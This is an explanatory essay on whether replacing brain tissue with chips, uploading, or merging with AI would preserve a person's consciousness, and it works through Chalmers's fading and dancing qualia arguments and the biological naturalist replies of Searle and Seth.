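# The risk of losing consciousness by replacing brain functions with AI components

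## What it would mean to lose consciousness through brain replacement

Some people propose replacing parts of the human brain with electronics, or joining the brain to artificial intelligence, to live longer or keep pace with machines. Since at least 1980, philosophers have discussed the risk that the resulting being could talk and act as the person did before, or perform better, while experiencing little or nothing.

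Suppose a patient has a disease that slowly kills her neurons. Over a year, surgeons replace the cells with chips, a small batch at a time. Each chip receives the signals its neuron used to receive and sends the signals the neuron would have sent. Every month a doctor asks how she is, and she says that she is well, that coffee tastes the same as ever and that her knee still hurts in the cold. By December she has no neurons left, and she gives the same answers. The monthly records would look the same whether or not these answers are true. They may be true, but it is also possible that the taste and the pain faded over the summer and were gone by autumn, so that in December she speaks without experiencing anything.

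### Consciousness

Consciousness here means having experiences. Philosophers usually follow Thomas Nagel's wording in *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974), that an organism is conscious if there is something it is like to be that organism. Being a bat probably feels like something, while being a stone probably doesn't. Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or a headache feels, qualia.

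Intelligence differs from consciousness because it concerns what a system can do. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Seth uses Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and suggests that an ant learning its way home across a desert arguably shows some of it. He allows that intelligence and consciousness may depend on each other in practice. Regret, for instance, plausibly requires an ability to reason about the consequences of one's actions. In principle, though, a system could behave intelligently without being conscious.

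Wakefulness also differs from consciousness. *Can she hear me?*, a 2026 paper on severe brain injury, describes patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome (formerly called the vegetative state) who open their eyes, yawn and go through cycles of sleep and waking, yet show no awareness of their surroundings. Conversely, *Bridging dream and wake states* reports that people dreaming in rapid-eye-movement sleep have experiences, often with strong emotion and some self-awareness.

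Behaviour can also mislead. *The Role of Life History Questionnaires in Defining Individualised Goals of Care* describes cognitive motor dissociation, a condition in which patients who seem unresponsive show signs of cognition on brain scans. The patient with the chips might have the opposite problem, behaving as she always has while experiencing nothing. Absence seizures, a form of epilepsy that *Neuropsychology of Consciousness* discusses, are a little closer to her case, since a person having one briefly looks awake without being conscious. Even then, some minimal experience may remain, and looking awake involves far less than a year of ordinary conversation.

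### Substrate and functional organization

The substrate of a mind is the physical material its processes run on, such as living neurons or silicon chips. A mind's functional organization is the pattern of causal relations among its parts, inputs and outputs, regardless of what the parts are made of. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, the philosopher Chalmers (1995) specifies such a pattern by the number of components, the possible states of each, and how each component's next state and the system's output depend on the components' earlier states and the inputs.

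A small circuit illustrates the definition. It has a button, a lamp and three parts (A, B and C) that can each be on or off. Part A is on if the button was down a moment earlier. Part B is on if A was on a moment earlier. Part C is on if, a moment earlier, A was on and B was off. The lamp lights one moment after C comes on. If someone presses and holds the button, the circuit runs as follows.

| Moment | Button | A | B | C | Lamp |
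|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | down | off | off | off | dark |
| 1 | down | on | off | off | dark |
| 2 | down | on | on | on | dark |
| 3 | down | on | on | off | lit |
| 4 | down | on | on | off | dark |

The lamp flashes once per press, however long the person holds the button. An engineer could build this circuit from transistors, and a plumber could build it from tanks and valves, with a full tank counting as "on". They would have different substrates but the same functional organization. If they were also in corresponding states, such as both being at moment 2, they would be functional isomorphs. Chalmers requires corresponding states because otherwise his sleeping twin would count as sharing his organization, even though the twin does not share his experiences. A single spring-loaded switch that flashed the lamp once per press would behave like both devices, but it would not be an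 isomorph of either at this level of detail, because it has no A, B and C.

For a brain, the description has to be detailed enough to determine everything the person is disposed to do. Chalmers thinks a neuron-by-neuron description is probably enough and a coarser one might be.

The plumber's device and the engineer's device both flash once per press because they share the same organization. Only the plumber's is wet, since wetness depends on the substrate. Chalmers holds that consciousness is like the flashing: any functional isomorph of a conscious system has the same experiences, whatever it is made of. He calls this the principle of organizational invariance. People who think consciousness is more like the wetness expect a silicon isomorph to lack it, just as a simulated rainstorm is not wet (an example from Chalmers 2014, in *Mind Uploading*).

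Most people can imagine an isomorph with no inner life, but that does not settle whether one could exist. Philosophers have long discussed a more extreme case, the zombie, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* entry defines as exactly like us in all physical respects but without conscious experiences. Many philosophers think zombies are conceivable, some think they are possible, and hardly anyone thinks they exist. The patient with the chips is not a zombie in this sense, because her brain differs physically from ours, so someone who thinks zombies are impossible can still worry that she might lose consciousness.

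The dispute over brain replacement concerns what the laws of nature allow, which philosophers call nomological possibility. Chalmers draws an analogy with physics, where being able to make sense of a world without relativity does not refute Einstein. Similarly, a coherent story about an unconscious isomorph does not settle whether one could exist in our world.

Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, points out that organizational invariance is a conditional claim about what an isomorph would experience if one existed. The principle could be true even if the laws of nature ruled out any isomorph of a human brain that is not built of neurons and similar cells. In that case the patient could take no comfort from it, because her chips would not do everything her neurons did.

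### Three routes

*Gradual replacement* is the route in the patient's case. Philosophers most often discuss the version Chalmers calls nanotransfer, in which a tiny device attaches itself to one neuron, learns to simulate its behaviour, takes its place and moves on to the next. Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, calculate that finishing in 100 days would mean replacing 10,000 neurons every second. Finishing in a year would still require about 2,700 a second. The worry specific to this route is that experience might shrink or stop while the person goes on functioning, without anyone, perhaps including her, ever being able to tell that it had happened.

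*Scan-and-copy uploading* would recreate a person's brain as a computer model. In one proposed form, technicians freeze the brain, analyse it layer by layer, record the neurons and their connections, and load the result into the model. This destroys the original brain. The procedure raises worries about whether the running model would have experiences and, if so, whether the original person would be the one having them. In *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, an interview with the science journalist Horgan, the philosopher Susan Schneider predicted that the best possible outcome would be a "digital doppelganger", which might or might not be conscious, and that the original person would be dead.

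*Attaching an AI* keeps the brain in place while an external system takes over more and more of its functions. Public proposals to merge with AI are often of this kind, and Schneider mentioned companies that want to connect the brain to the cloud without a keyboard. The neurons are still there, so the person may well remain conscious. The worry is that she will go on having experiences while the AI does most of the thinking or acting. She might also hand over so many functions that little of her mental life still takes place in her brain.

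The routes can combine in practice. Schneider imagines a shop in 2040 where customers may soon be able to buy "Merge", a package that would augment their mental functions and transfer all of those functions to the cloud over five years. A customer who started with an AI attached to her brain would end up with no brain function of her own.

### Three losses

The patient could lose all conscious experience. Chalmers writes that if all that remained of him were an upload with no capacity for consciousness, arguably he would not exist, and at best he would have "a sort of zombified existence".

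She could instead be replaced by someone else who is fully conscious. Chalmers imagines a molecule-for-molecule twin who has the same kinds of experience as he does. Anyone who killed Chalmers and spared the twin would still have killed Chalmers. Schneider likewise treats the loss of the self, which she calls "brain drain", as a separate concern from the loss of consciousness.

Or she could stay conscious and lose control. John Searle, a philosopher who thinks consciousness depends on the biology of the brain, imagined a patient who loses both control and experience. In the passage Chalmers quotes, doctors hold up a red object before a man whose brain they are replacing with silicon. He wants to cry out that he is going blind, but he hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. His experience then shrinks to nothing while his behaviour stays the same.

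Writers on uploading often recommend gradual replacement as the safer route, and it matters which of these losses they mean. The main dispute is about identity. Wiley and Koene, who both work in organizations devoted to brain preservation and uploading, argue against the popular view that slow replacement preserves the person while scan-and-copy kills her and makes a copy. To make the comparison fair, they suppose that the scan is used to build a physical brain of artificial neurons, atom-for-atom identical to the one slow replacement would have produced. They then introduce an intermediate case, instant replacement, in which artificial neurons replace all the original ones at once.

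Wiley and Koene argue that instant replacement differs from scan-and-copy only in distance and from slow replacement only in speed. Even a substitute right next to its neuron sits some 10 to 100 microns away, so the neural function always moves across a gap. They can find no distance or speed at which one person would plausibly turn into another, and they cannot make sense of a gradual blend of two persons. They conclude that slow replacement and scan-and-copy should be judged the same way, and they favour the view that the person survives both.

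Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, replies that speed matters for ordinary objects. A tree survives the loss and regrowth of its leaves, but replacing all its cells at once would produce a new tree. He explains the difference by immanent causation, in which an object's earlier states cause its later ones. In his toy model, an object has 100 parts, and a new part needs three units of time to become integrated with the rest. If one part changes per unit of time, 97 parts are established at any moment, and these are almost entirely responsible for producing the object's next state. The number of established parts falls to 85 at five changes per unit, 70 at ten, and zero if all the parts change at once. Weber argues that slow replacement therefore turns a single brain from tissue into silicon, whereas instant replacement and scan-and-copy destroy one brain and supply another.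 He considers it reasonable to think that a person could survive only the slow procedure.

This disagreement does not address whether the patient would still have experiences. Wiley and Koene assume that the artificial brain works perfectly and carries a mind that continues the old one. They also remark that people sometimes use "consciousness" to mean personal identity, which makes the two issues easy to confuse. Weber assumes that a brain of mixed tissue and silicon supports a continuous mental life, but acknowledges in a note that on biological accounts of the mind it probably would not. If those accounts are right, replacing the brain slowly does not protect the patient's experience, and she might pass Weber's test by having one continuous brain from January to December yet feel nothing by the end.

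### Who holds what

Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on how a system is organized. Chalmers, the view's best-known defender in this debate, supports it mainly with the fading qualia argument, a thought experiment about replacing a brain neuron by neuron. He would happily undergo gradual uploading if the alternative were an increasingly slow biological life, though he would hesitate before a destructive scan. Computational functionalists, as Seth defines them, go further, holding that the right computations are enough for consciousness.

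Biological naturalists such as Searle and Seth reject that claim. Seth believes that only living systems are conscious, and not necessarily all of them, but he does not rule out a conscious artefact that is sufficiently like a living thing. Proponents of integrated information theory tie consciousness to a system's physical cause-effect structure, and others tie it to the brain's electromagnetic fields. On both views, a chip could reproduce a neuron's signals and still lack what consciousness requires. Daniel Dennett, by contrast, denied that any facts about experience remain once we know how a system functions, so on his view a patient who functions exactly as before has no separate experience that could have been lost.

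Others focus mainly on what to do while the question stays open. Mogensen thinks one can resist Chalmers's argument without insisting that silicon brains must be unconscious. Schneider suspects that tests could eventually reveal whether chips support experience, and she would be wary of even a single chip until then. Nicholas Agar argues that it is irrational to upload as long as there is a real chance that the upload would not be conscious.

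## The case that gradual replacement preserves consciousness

The Oxford philosopher Stephen Law recently gave a short version of the functionalist case, reported by NDTV. He imagines a year-long replacement like the patient's and asks whether you would notice, and whether your consciousness would gradually fade as the "fleshy neurones" disappeared. He sees no obvious reason why it would. He compares the procedure to fitting a new carburettor in a car, where it doesn't matter what the part is made of as long as it takes in petrol and air and passes them to the pistons. By the end of the year your brain is a machine and you are still conscious, so a machine can be conscious, "or at least that's the argument", Law says.

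The comparison works for cars because a carburettor has only one job. Biological naturalists think neurons contribute more to experience than passing on signals, so the comparison assumes they are wrong. As with the patient's monthly answers, your reporting no change would also do little to settle whether your experience had changed.

The longer versions of the case start from how little anyone understands about how matter produces consciousness. Opponents of functionalism describe outlandish systems organized like a brain. Ned Block imagined the population of China playing the part of the neurons, and Searle imagined water pipes and wind machines. Both found it absurd that such a system would feel anything. Chalmers answers that it seems just as absurd for a hundred billion neurons to feel anything, and yet brains do. In his paper on uploading, he adds that nobody can explain how either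 silicon or neurons could be conscious, and that he knows of no principled difference that would favour neurons. His default view is therefore that both can be conscious.

A default is weak support for such a large decision, and he concedes that a debate conducted this way tends to end in a stand-off, with each side citing its intuitions. The replacement scenario is meant to resolve this. Anyone who thinks that the brain is conscious and the chip brain is not has to explain what happens to consciousness at the stages in between.

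### Early versions

Philosophers first used the gradual replacement scenario in arguments with Searle. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) claims that running the right program is not enough for a mind, which also needs the causal powers of a brain. The same journal published Pylyshyn's commentary, *The 'causal power' of machines* (1980), and, two years later, Steven Savitt's note on the "brain simulator reply", the objection that a program copying a Chinese speaker's neurons would understand Chinese. Chalmers lists both among the early discussions of neural replacement. The scenario challenges Searle's view because someone who credits neurons with a special power must say when that power is lost as the neurons are replaced.

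Cuda (1985) uses the gradual replacement argument against physicalists who, like Searle, reject functionalism because it implies that a brain simulator built from water pipes would be conscious. He does not try to prove functionalism or address dualist objections to it. In his version, neurons are replaced by homunculi, tiny people who know a great deal of neurophysiology and carry devices that can read and change a neuron's state. If homunculi can replace neurons without any loss of consciousness, these physicalists have to give up their objection.

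The roboticist Hans Moravec, who had a practical purpose, imagines the reader awake on an operating table with the skull open in *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from his book *Mind Children* (1988). A robot surgeon places a hand equipped with microscopic instruments on the brain, scans the first few millimetres and records the pulses passing among the neurons. It uses these measurements to write a program that models the layer. It then gives the program the same inputs as the tissue and adjusts it until its outputs match the tissue's almost perfectly.

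Then you receive a button. While you hold it down, electrodes replace the tissue's signals with the program's output. "You should experience no difference," Moravec writes. Once you are satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, cuts the layer away and moves on to the next. Eventually your skull is empty, though you have never lost consciousness "or even your train of thought". The surgeon withdraws its hand, your old body dies, and after a moment of quiet and dark you open your eyes in a new one.

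Moravec wanted to keep up with machines. Neurons switch fewer than a thousand times a second, and he expected a transferred mind to think a thousand times faster. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, he allows readers to treat the operation as a thought experiment but says he considers such proposals real and highly desirable possibilities. The story in *After Life* assumes that experience survives. The surgeon's measurements can confirm that the program sends the right signals, and the patient can use the button to confirm that nothing seems different to her. Neither would persuade someone who thinks that experience could change while signals and reports stayed the same.

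*What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?* (Özkural, 2018) discusses a supporting argument from the AI researcher Marvin Minsky. A simulation that functioned exactly as a brain does would claim to be conscious, and we would have no reason to think it was lying. Özkural calls this quite convincing but objects that experience might mirror the brain's electrical signals and still be physically distinct from them. The simulation could then say something false without lying. Chalmers's main argument is about such a speaker, one who is sincere and rational but wrong.

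### Fading qualia

Chalmers published the argument in 1995 and again in his book *The Conscious Mind* (1996). He uses it to defend organizational invariance, the principle that any system with the same functional organization as a conscious system has the same experiences.

The principle implies that an isomorph of a conscious person has experiences. It also implies that these are the same as the person's, so if the person sees red, the isomorph cannot see blue. Chalmers uses a separate thought experiment for each claim, with fading qualia addressing the first.

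Chalmers supposes, in order to refute the idea, that a functional isomorph of him could experience nothing because its parts are silicon. He calls this isomorph Robot and constructs a series of systems that leads from himself to it. In the first system, a chip replaces one neuron. Converters turn the incoming electrical signals and chemical ions into digital signals, the chip computes a response, and other converters turn the result into the electrical and chemical outputs the neuron would have produced. In the second system, chips replace two neighbouring neurons, and a digital link joins the chips directly, with no need for converters between them. As the region of chips grows, biochemistry plays a part only at its edge, and in the last system it plays no essential part anywhere. If the brain's glial (non-neuronal) cells contribute to how it functions, chips replace those too.

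All these systems share Chalmers's functional organization, so they are disposed to behave as he does. In his example, which is set at a basketball game, Chalmers is at one end of the series and sees bright red and yellow uniforms, hears the crowd, smells junk food and has a throbbing headache. At the other end, Robot behaves the same way in the same scene but experiences nothing, so the experience must disappear somewhere between them.

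Consciousness might disappear all at once, so that replacing one more neuron with a chip would take a system from rich experience to none. An experimenter could then make a whole field of experience blink on and off by switching between that neuron and its chip. Chalmers objects that any particular threshold, such as a quarter or half of the neurons, would be arbitrary, and that the laws of nature would contain unexplained jumps unlike any known elsewhere. In chaotic systems, small causes can have large effects, but those effects still vary continuously with the cause, so intermediate cases exist.

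Chalmers's paper on uploading makes a sudden loss of consciousness seem even stranger. He supposes that a single component is crucial. Engineers could then replace it in ten or more smaller pieces. Either the person's experience would fade as the pieces were replaced, or one piece would be crucial, and the engineers could divide that piece again. An opponent who still insists on a sudden loss must eventually claim that some tiny part of one neuron makes the difference between a full conscious life and no consciousness at all.

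The alternative is that experience fades. Chalmers describes a system partway along the series, called Joe, whose experience is much degraded but not gone. Where Chalmers sees bright red, Joe perhaps sees a faded pink, and several shades that Chalmers can tell apart look the same to him. He experiences the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble and the headache as a very mild twinge. But because Joe is a functional isomorph of Chalmers, he still exclaims about the vivid uniforms, complains about the noise and claims to see many subtly different reds. On a functional account of judgment, he believes all of this, so he is wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing and has no way of finding out.

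Chalmers finds Joe much harder to believe in than Robot. If Robot has no experience, it may be reasonable to suppose that it makes false claims about experience, since "in a sense there is nobody in there to be wrong". But Joe is conscious, reasons normally and functions without impairment. In the cases we know, such beings can generally judge their own experience accurately unless something distracts them or their reason fails. Experience does fade in ordinary life, for instance as people fall asleep, but their functioning changes too, and a drowsy person doesn't believe that she is wide awake and having intense experiences. Dogs see fewer colours than people and also discriminate fewer, whereas Joe's visual system would still separate wavelengths as finely as ever even though his experience no longer reflected the differences.

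Searle had suggested how such a patient could avoid the mistake. In his example, a man who is going blind hears his own voice report a red object, and he knows what is happening to him but cannot say so. Chalmers replies that nothing in the brain could support the horrified beliefs. The remaining neurons are doing just what they did when they supported ordinary beliefs about the game, and Searle would hardly want to attribute the extra beliefs to the chips. Unless beliefs are independent of everything that happens in the brain, a change from "Nice basketball game" to "I seem to be stuck in a bad horror movie!" must involve some change in the processing, and by stipulation there is none.

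The argument can be set out as follows.

1. If a silicon isomorph of a conscious person could lack consciousness, then a series of systems could lead from the person to the isomorph by very small replacements, with the same functional organization throughout.
2. Somewhere in that series, consciousness would either vanish suddenly or fade through intermediate stages.
3. It is extremely implausible that consciousness would vanish suddenly.
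4. If it faded, some system in the series would be conscious, rational and functionally unimpaired, yet massively mistaken about its own experience.
5. It is very implausible that such a system could exist.
6. So it is very unlikely that a silicon isomorph of a conscious person could lack consciousness.

The argument depends most on the fifth step, which denies that a healthy, rational mind could be so wrong about itself. Chalmers bases this step on the minds we know, all of which are biological, and extends it to minds that are partly silicon. The argument depends next most on the third step, which rules out a sudden loss. The second step has also drawn criticism, because consciousness might have vague boundaries, in which case its two options might not be the only ones.

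Chalmers denies that his argument, which proceeds by a series of tiny steps, relies on the same reasoning as the old puzzle of the heap. In that puzzle, a million grains of sand make a heap, and taking away one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, so by repetition a single grain is a heap. Chalmers does not assume that if one system in the series is conscious, the next must be too. He grants that experience could in principle fade smoothly from full to none across the series, but argues that the systems in between are implausible for a separate reason.

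The same reasoning applies to replacements that aren't made of silicon. Chalmers imagines homunculi replacing neurons one at a time, until a whole population of them controls the body by radio. The homunculi could then take over each other's tasks, tracking each component's state on paper, until only one was doing all the work. He says that if these changes preserve the causal organization, the system as a whole has the original experiences, although the homunculus does not thereby share them. Someone who finds this incredible can conclude instead that one of the argument's premises is false. Chalmers accepts the result and gives its strangeness little weight against the premises, because he considers intuitions about which systems could be conscious unreliable.

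### Dancing qualia

Someone could accept everything so far and still expect the patient's experiences to change. Özkural thinks a brain simulation would probably have experiences organized much as ours are, but with a different "texture" because the physical material is different. The simulation would insist that nothing had changed, and it would not remember how things used to feel, because it would replay its old memories in the new texture.

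The fading argument cannot rule out that replacement changes experiences without removing them. If an experience changes gradually from red to blue, the intermediate systems experience intermediate colours, and they need not be badly mistaken. When they say that they see two different shades, they do, and when they say that an experience is intense, it is. Chalmers therefore needs a second argument. Suppose that he and his silicon isomorph look at identical apples, and he sees red while the isomorph has the experience he would call blue. He again imagines a series of systems between them, with chips making up ten per cent of the brain, then twenty per cent, and so on. Red and blue are too far apart to be connected by ten steps that are each too small to notice. So two neighbouring systems must have noticeably different experiences, although they differ in at most a tenth of their makeup.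 He takes himself as one of them and calls the other Bill. The only physical difference between them is one circuit, which is neural in Chalmers and silicon in Bill.

Surgeons now install a copy of Bill's silicon circuit in Chalmers's head as a backup. A switch determines which of the two circuits affects the rest of his brain, though both can receive inputs all the time so that their states stay in step. At first, Chalmers sees the apple as red, because the idle silicon circuit has no influence on his processing. After someone flips the switch, he is in effect Bill with an unused clump of neurons attached, so he sees blue, as Bill does. If someone flips the switch back and forth, his experience of the apple alternates between red and blue.

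He does not notice the flip, because the silicon circuit affects the rest of his brain exactly as the neural one would have. His functional organization therefore develops as it would have without the flip, and nothing makes him jump, exclaim or get distracted. Even if he is staring at the apple and attending to its colour, he forms no new judgment about it.

In steps, the argument runs as follows.

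1. If functional isomorphs could have clearly different experiences, then two of them could differ in at most a tenth of their makeup and still have noticeably different experiences.
2. In that case one person could carry both versions of the circuit, and a switch between them would change the person's experience back and forth without changing the functional organization.
3. Because the organization stays the same, the person would notice nothing, even while paying full attention.
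4. It is extremely implausible that a rational, attentive person could fail to notice so large a change.
5. So it is extremely implausible that functional isomorphs could have clearly different experiences.

The argument depends most on its fourth step, which concerns a change in experience over time, whereas the fading argument concerned Joe's errors about a steady experience. It also depends on the third step, which assumes that noticing something requires a difference in how the brain functions. Chalmers thinks denying this would place judgments in something like a disembodied mind.

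Moravec's button has the same effect as the switch, and Moravec and Chalmers expect the same report from the person who presses it. Chalmers says that his experiment is possible in principle, though immensely difficult in practice, but that running it would be pointless because we already know he would report that the apple had stayed red throughout. He thinks that this result would leave him more convinced than before and would be hard to dispute seriously, although it would not be proof. That seems to overstate what the experiment would show. If both sides predict the same report, hearing it gives neither side a reason to change its view, so support for preservation has to come from the premise that people notice large changes in their experience.

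A defender of gradual replacement has a better reason to keep the premise that we would notice changes in our experience. The molecules in a living neuron change constantly while the neuron goes on doing the same job. Natural selection would keep the job stable, since survival depends on it, but need not keep the underlying details stable. If experience depended on those details, the colours we experience might be switching right now without our noticing. We dismiss this idea because we assume that we would notice. An opponent who gives up that assumption when silicon replaces neurons can no longer use it to dismiss the same doubt about ordinary brains. She could answer that some biological details matter to experience and happen to be stable, but she would need to say which ones and why they should be stable.

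The switch cannot rule out every difference. The isomorph might see a marginally darker red, differing from the original by ten steps, each too small to notice. Chalmers considers so small a difference harmless, though he thinks it would be an odd way for the world to be. Engineers could catch smaller differences by replacing a larger circuit, but if they exchanged half the brain at once, a critic could say that the switch had created a new person with no earlier experience to compare. Chalmers thinks they might go as high as a fifth or a quarter. In practice the problem may be milder, because colour experience probably depends on a small part of the visual cortex, which engineers could replace all at once.

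Three other gaps concern speed, history and attention. A circuit that runs much faster than the rest of the brain cannot be swapped in directly, so perhaps speed alone could alter experience, although one could test a slowed-down version. A switch cannot change a person's past, so perhaps two physically identical people could see different colours because one was born in the southern hemisphere. Colours at the edge of vision might change while the person was not attending to them. Chalmers regards all three possibilities as coherent but arbitrary. The last, for example, would presumably require an inverted colour to flip back whenever the person attended to it.

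To defend his view, Özkural must either rely on one of these gaps or deny that people notice large changes. His point about memory suggests how he might deny it. If the brain re-creates its memory of red in whatever texture it currently has, the person has nothing stable to compare the new colour with. Chalmers would answer that he is watching the apple when the flip happens, and that he ought to notice such a vivid change however his older memories work.

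The dancing argument also applies to complete loss. If experience faded on the way to Robot, two nearby systems in the series would differ noticeably in how vivid their experiences were, and the switch would make the uniforms go from vivid to tepid and back without anyone noticing. In 1995 Chalmers found this even more convincing than the fading qualia argument. He expected some opponents to accept Joe but called the dancing scenario an order of magnitude harder to accept. Mogensen reports that Chalmers has since changed his mind and, in work from 2010, treats the fading argument as the stronger. The uploading paper likewise uses fading to argue that uploads are conscious. It mentions dancing only briefly, as an extension of the reasoning that strongly suggests their experiences would also be the same.

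### The strength of the conclusion

Chalmers offers both as plausibility arguments. He thinks such a principle can't be proven, since nobody can even disprove the hypothesis that there is only one conscious being in the world. He compares his scenarios to Schrödinger's cat, the quantum mechanics thought experiment about a cat that seems to be both alive and dead. The thought experiment did not settle which interpretation of the theory is right, but proponents of every interpretation have to explain the cat, and some explanations are more believable than others. Similarly, a biological naturalist can believe in Joe without contradicting herself, but doing so makes her view less plausible. How much less depends on how confident one should be that healthy minds know their own experience.

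Chalmers claims that in our world the right functional organization always brings experience with it. He does not claim that consciousness is nothing more than functional organization, because his arguments concern only what the laws of nature allow. He calls this position nonreductive functionalism. It is compatible with property dualism, the view that experience involves fundamental properties over and above the physical ones, which Chalmers himself holds. So a person can believe that consciousness involves more than physical properties and still expect the patient with the chips to remain conscious.

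The conclusion is also useful only if someone can build a functional isomorph of a human brain. Chalmers answers the objection that the scenario is science fiction by saying that a practical obstacle, such as a lack of room in the skull for the chips, would not affect the principle. He argues that gradual replacement is surely possible between some systems, and that it would be arbitrary if the principle held only for them. In the uploading paper, he calls the possibility of isomorphs a substantive claim and assumes it in order to discuss whether they would be conscious.

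### Why Chalmers prefers gradual uploading

With that assumption in place, Chalmers imagines a society in which many people have had part of their brains replaced. If consciousness can vanish suddenly, some of these people are one tiny replacement away from losing it, and others may have experience that flickers in and out. If it fades, some people have badly degraded experience but insist that nothing has changed. He finds both hard to take seriously. He concludes that the most plausible hypothesis is that partial uploads stay fully conscious, and that we can infer from a series of fuller and fuller uploads that a complete upload is conscious too.

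He also predicts that the practice would convince most people. Few would seriously doubt that friends and relatives with a few chips in their brains were conscious if they behaved normally, and suspecting uploads of being zombies would come to seem like suspecting it of people of another ethnicity or gender. The prediction is believable, but such acceptance would be poor evidence that experience survives, since the friends and relatives would behave the same way if their experience had faded. For the same reason, a society that was wrong about this might never correct the mistake.

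Chalmers calls gradual uploading "certainly the safest method of uploading" because he thinks it gives the original person a better chance of surviving, and his argument for survival depends on consciousness lasting throughout. Organizational invariance alone doesn't favor the gradual method, because it applies to an isomorph however it was made. If a destructive scan produced a good enough copy, the copy would be an isomorph just as the patient is in December, and the principle implies that both would be conscious.

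Chalmers imagines a man called Dave, whose doctors replace one per cent of his brain each month for a hundred months. It is hard to believe that any one month's replacement turns Dave into someone else, and if none does, the final upload is Dave. To strengthen the case, Chalmers supposes that Dave's brain stays active throughout. He argues that replacing a neuron or a small group of neurons does not interrupt Dave's consciousness, so it continues from moment to moment as a single stream through the whole process. He concludes that Dave survives, because he considers continuity of consciousness an extremely strong basis for saying that a person has continued to exist.

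He sees no difference in principle if the procedure takes hours or minutes. If it takes only seconds, the surgeons replace large chunks of brain from one moment to the next, and the case for an unbroken stream of consciousness becomes less secure. If they replace everything at once, there are no intermediate stages to connect the person before the procedure with the person after it. This is why he is reasonably confident about surviving gradual uploading but unsure about surviving destructive uploading.

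The first step of Dave's argument, that replacing a few neurons leaves his consciousness intact, comes from the fading qualia argument. Anyone who rejects the fading qualia argument therefore loses Chalmers's main reason for thinking gradual replacement is safer than a scan.

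## The case that consciousness depends on living tissue

Biological naturalists reject the fading qualia argument because they think experience depends on what living brain tissue does, not only on the signals its cells exchange. They disagree about which property of the tissue matters, and so about what would happen to the patient with the chips. Some expect her experience to shrink while her behaviour stays the same, and others expect her behaviour to change too.

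### Searle and the brain's causal powers

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines sitting in a room with an English rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters by their shapes. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He follows the rules and passes back answers that a native speaker could have written, yet he understands no Chinese. A computer running the same program also has only rules and shapes, so he concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. In a later passage, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he extends this to consciousness, arguing that because machines of any material can run the same program, the program leaves out the powers specific to a biological brain. A functionalist can reply, as Chalmers does about the lone homunculus, that the man is one component of a larger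 system, which may have the understanding he lacks.

Searle regards the brain as a machine. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), he allows that silicon chips might think, for all anyone knows, but they would need causal powers equal to the brain's.

A simulated rainstorm is not wet, and a simulated brain might likewise lack the causal powers of a real one. A commenter on *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* replies that a simulated calculator does add numbers. Both examples are sound, because raining is not a computation but adding is, and even Seth accepts that simulating a computation reproduces it. The analogy therefore doesn't settle whether experience is more like adding or raining.

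The patient's chips fit neither example neatly. Unlike a model running on a separate computer, they take in real signals and release real chemicals where they meet living tissue, much as an artificial heart pumps real blood. The chips are sufficient if experience needs only the signals, but if it needs something else that neurons do, they might reproduce only the part of neurons' activity that affects behaviour.

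In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle imagines doctors replacing a failing brain with silicon bit by bit, with three possible outcomes. The patient's mental life might continue as before. His experience might shrink while his behaviour carries on, so that he goes blind, for example, but hears his own voice report a red object. Or his mental life might continue while he gradually loses the ability to act, until the doctors take him for dead though he is fully conscious. Searle uses these cases to distinguish the brain's ability to produce experience from its ability to produce behaviour. He thinks the first outcome is very unlikely, though he grants that nobody can exclude it by reasoning alone.

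Chalmers objects that nothing in the brain of the man going blind could support his horrified thoughts. This is a good objection, but a biological naturalist doesn't need to claim that the man has those thoughts. She can say that his experience shrinks without his realizing it, as Joe's does.

Hauskeller (2012), in *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, considers it an empirical question whether minds need the brain's special causal powers. He thinks we could settle it only by building an accurate emulation and seeing what happens. But the first two of Searle's outcomes would look the same to observers. Searle also leaves neuroscience to find out which powers matter, so the patient can't learn from his view alone whether her chips have them. Later biological naturalists have tried to identify these powers.

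### Seth on prediction and staying alive

Seth has developed the most detailed proposal, in his article on biological naturalism and in an essay for general readers, *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026). In the essay, he argues that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. He starts from predictive processing, a family of theories in which the brain constantly guesses what is causing its sensory signals. The brain compares the signals it expects with those that arrive, and reduces the mismatch by revising its guess or by acting to bring about the expected signals. Seth proposes that what we experience is the brain's current best guess.

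The brain also predicts the state of the body, mainly to control it. A predicted level can serve as a target that the body acts to reach. Blood pressure, for example, rises briefly when we stand up, which keeps us from fainting. Seth thinks emotions and moods arise from this kind of prediction, which would explain why they feel good or bad, whereas seeing a table mostly tells us what is there. He suspects that a shapeless feeling of simply being alive may underlie all other experience.

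Each neuron also regulates itself. It keeps rebuilding its own components and maintaining the membrane that separates it from its surroundings, a process biologists call autopoiesis, or self-production. Seth cites research suggesting that some neurons fire partly to prevent a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds. If so, the same electrical pulse can both carry a signal and help maintain the cell. Engineers can separate a computer's program from the hardware that runs it, but Seth doubts that anyone could make the same separation in a neuron.

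He connects the levels with the free energy principle, a mathematical account of how living things hold themselves together. An organism survives by staying within a narrow range of states, so it must avoid signals that would be improbable for a creature like itself. If its model gives a signal *s* the probability *p*(*s*), the surprise of that signal is −ln *p*(*s*), which grows as the signal becomes less likely. The organism can't measure this directly, but it can reduce a related quantity, variational free energy:

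*F* = −ln *p*(*s*) + *D*

*D* measures how far the organism's guess about the cause of the signal falls short of the best possible guess. It is never negative, so *F* is never smaller than the surprise, and keeping *F* low keeps surprise low. Suppose your temperature reaches 40°C. Correctly guessing that you have a fever lowers *D*, while sweating lowers the surprise by bringing your temperature back towards normal. Under standard assumptions, reducing *F* amounts to reducing prediction error.

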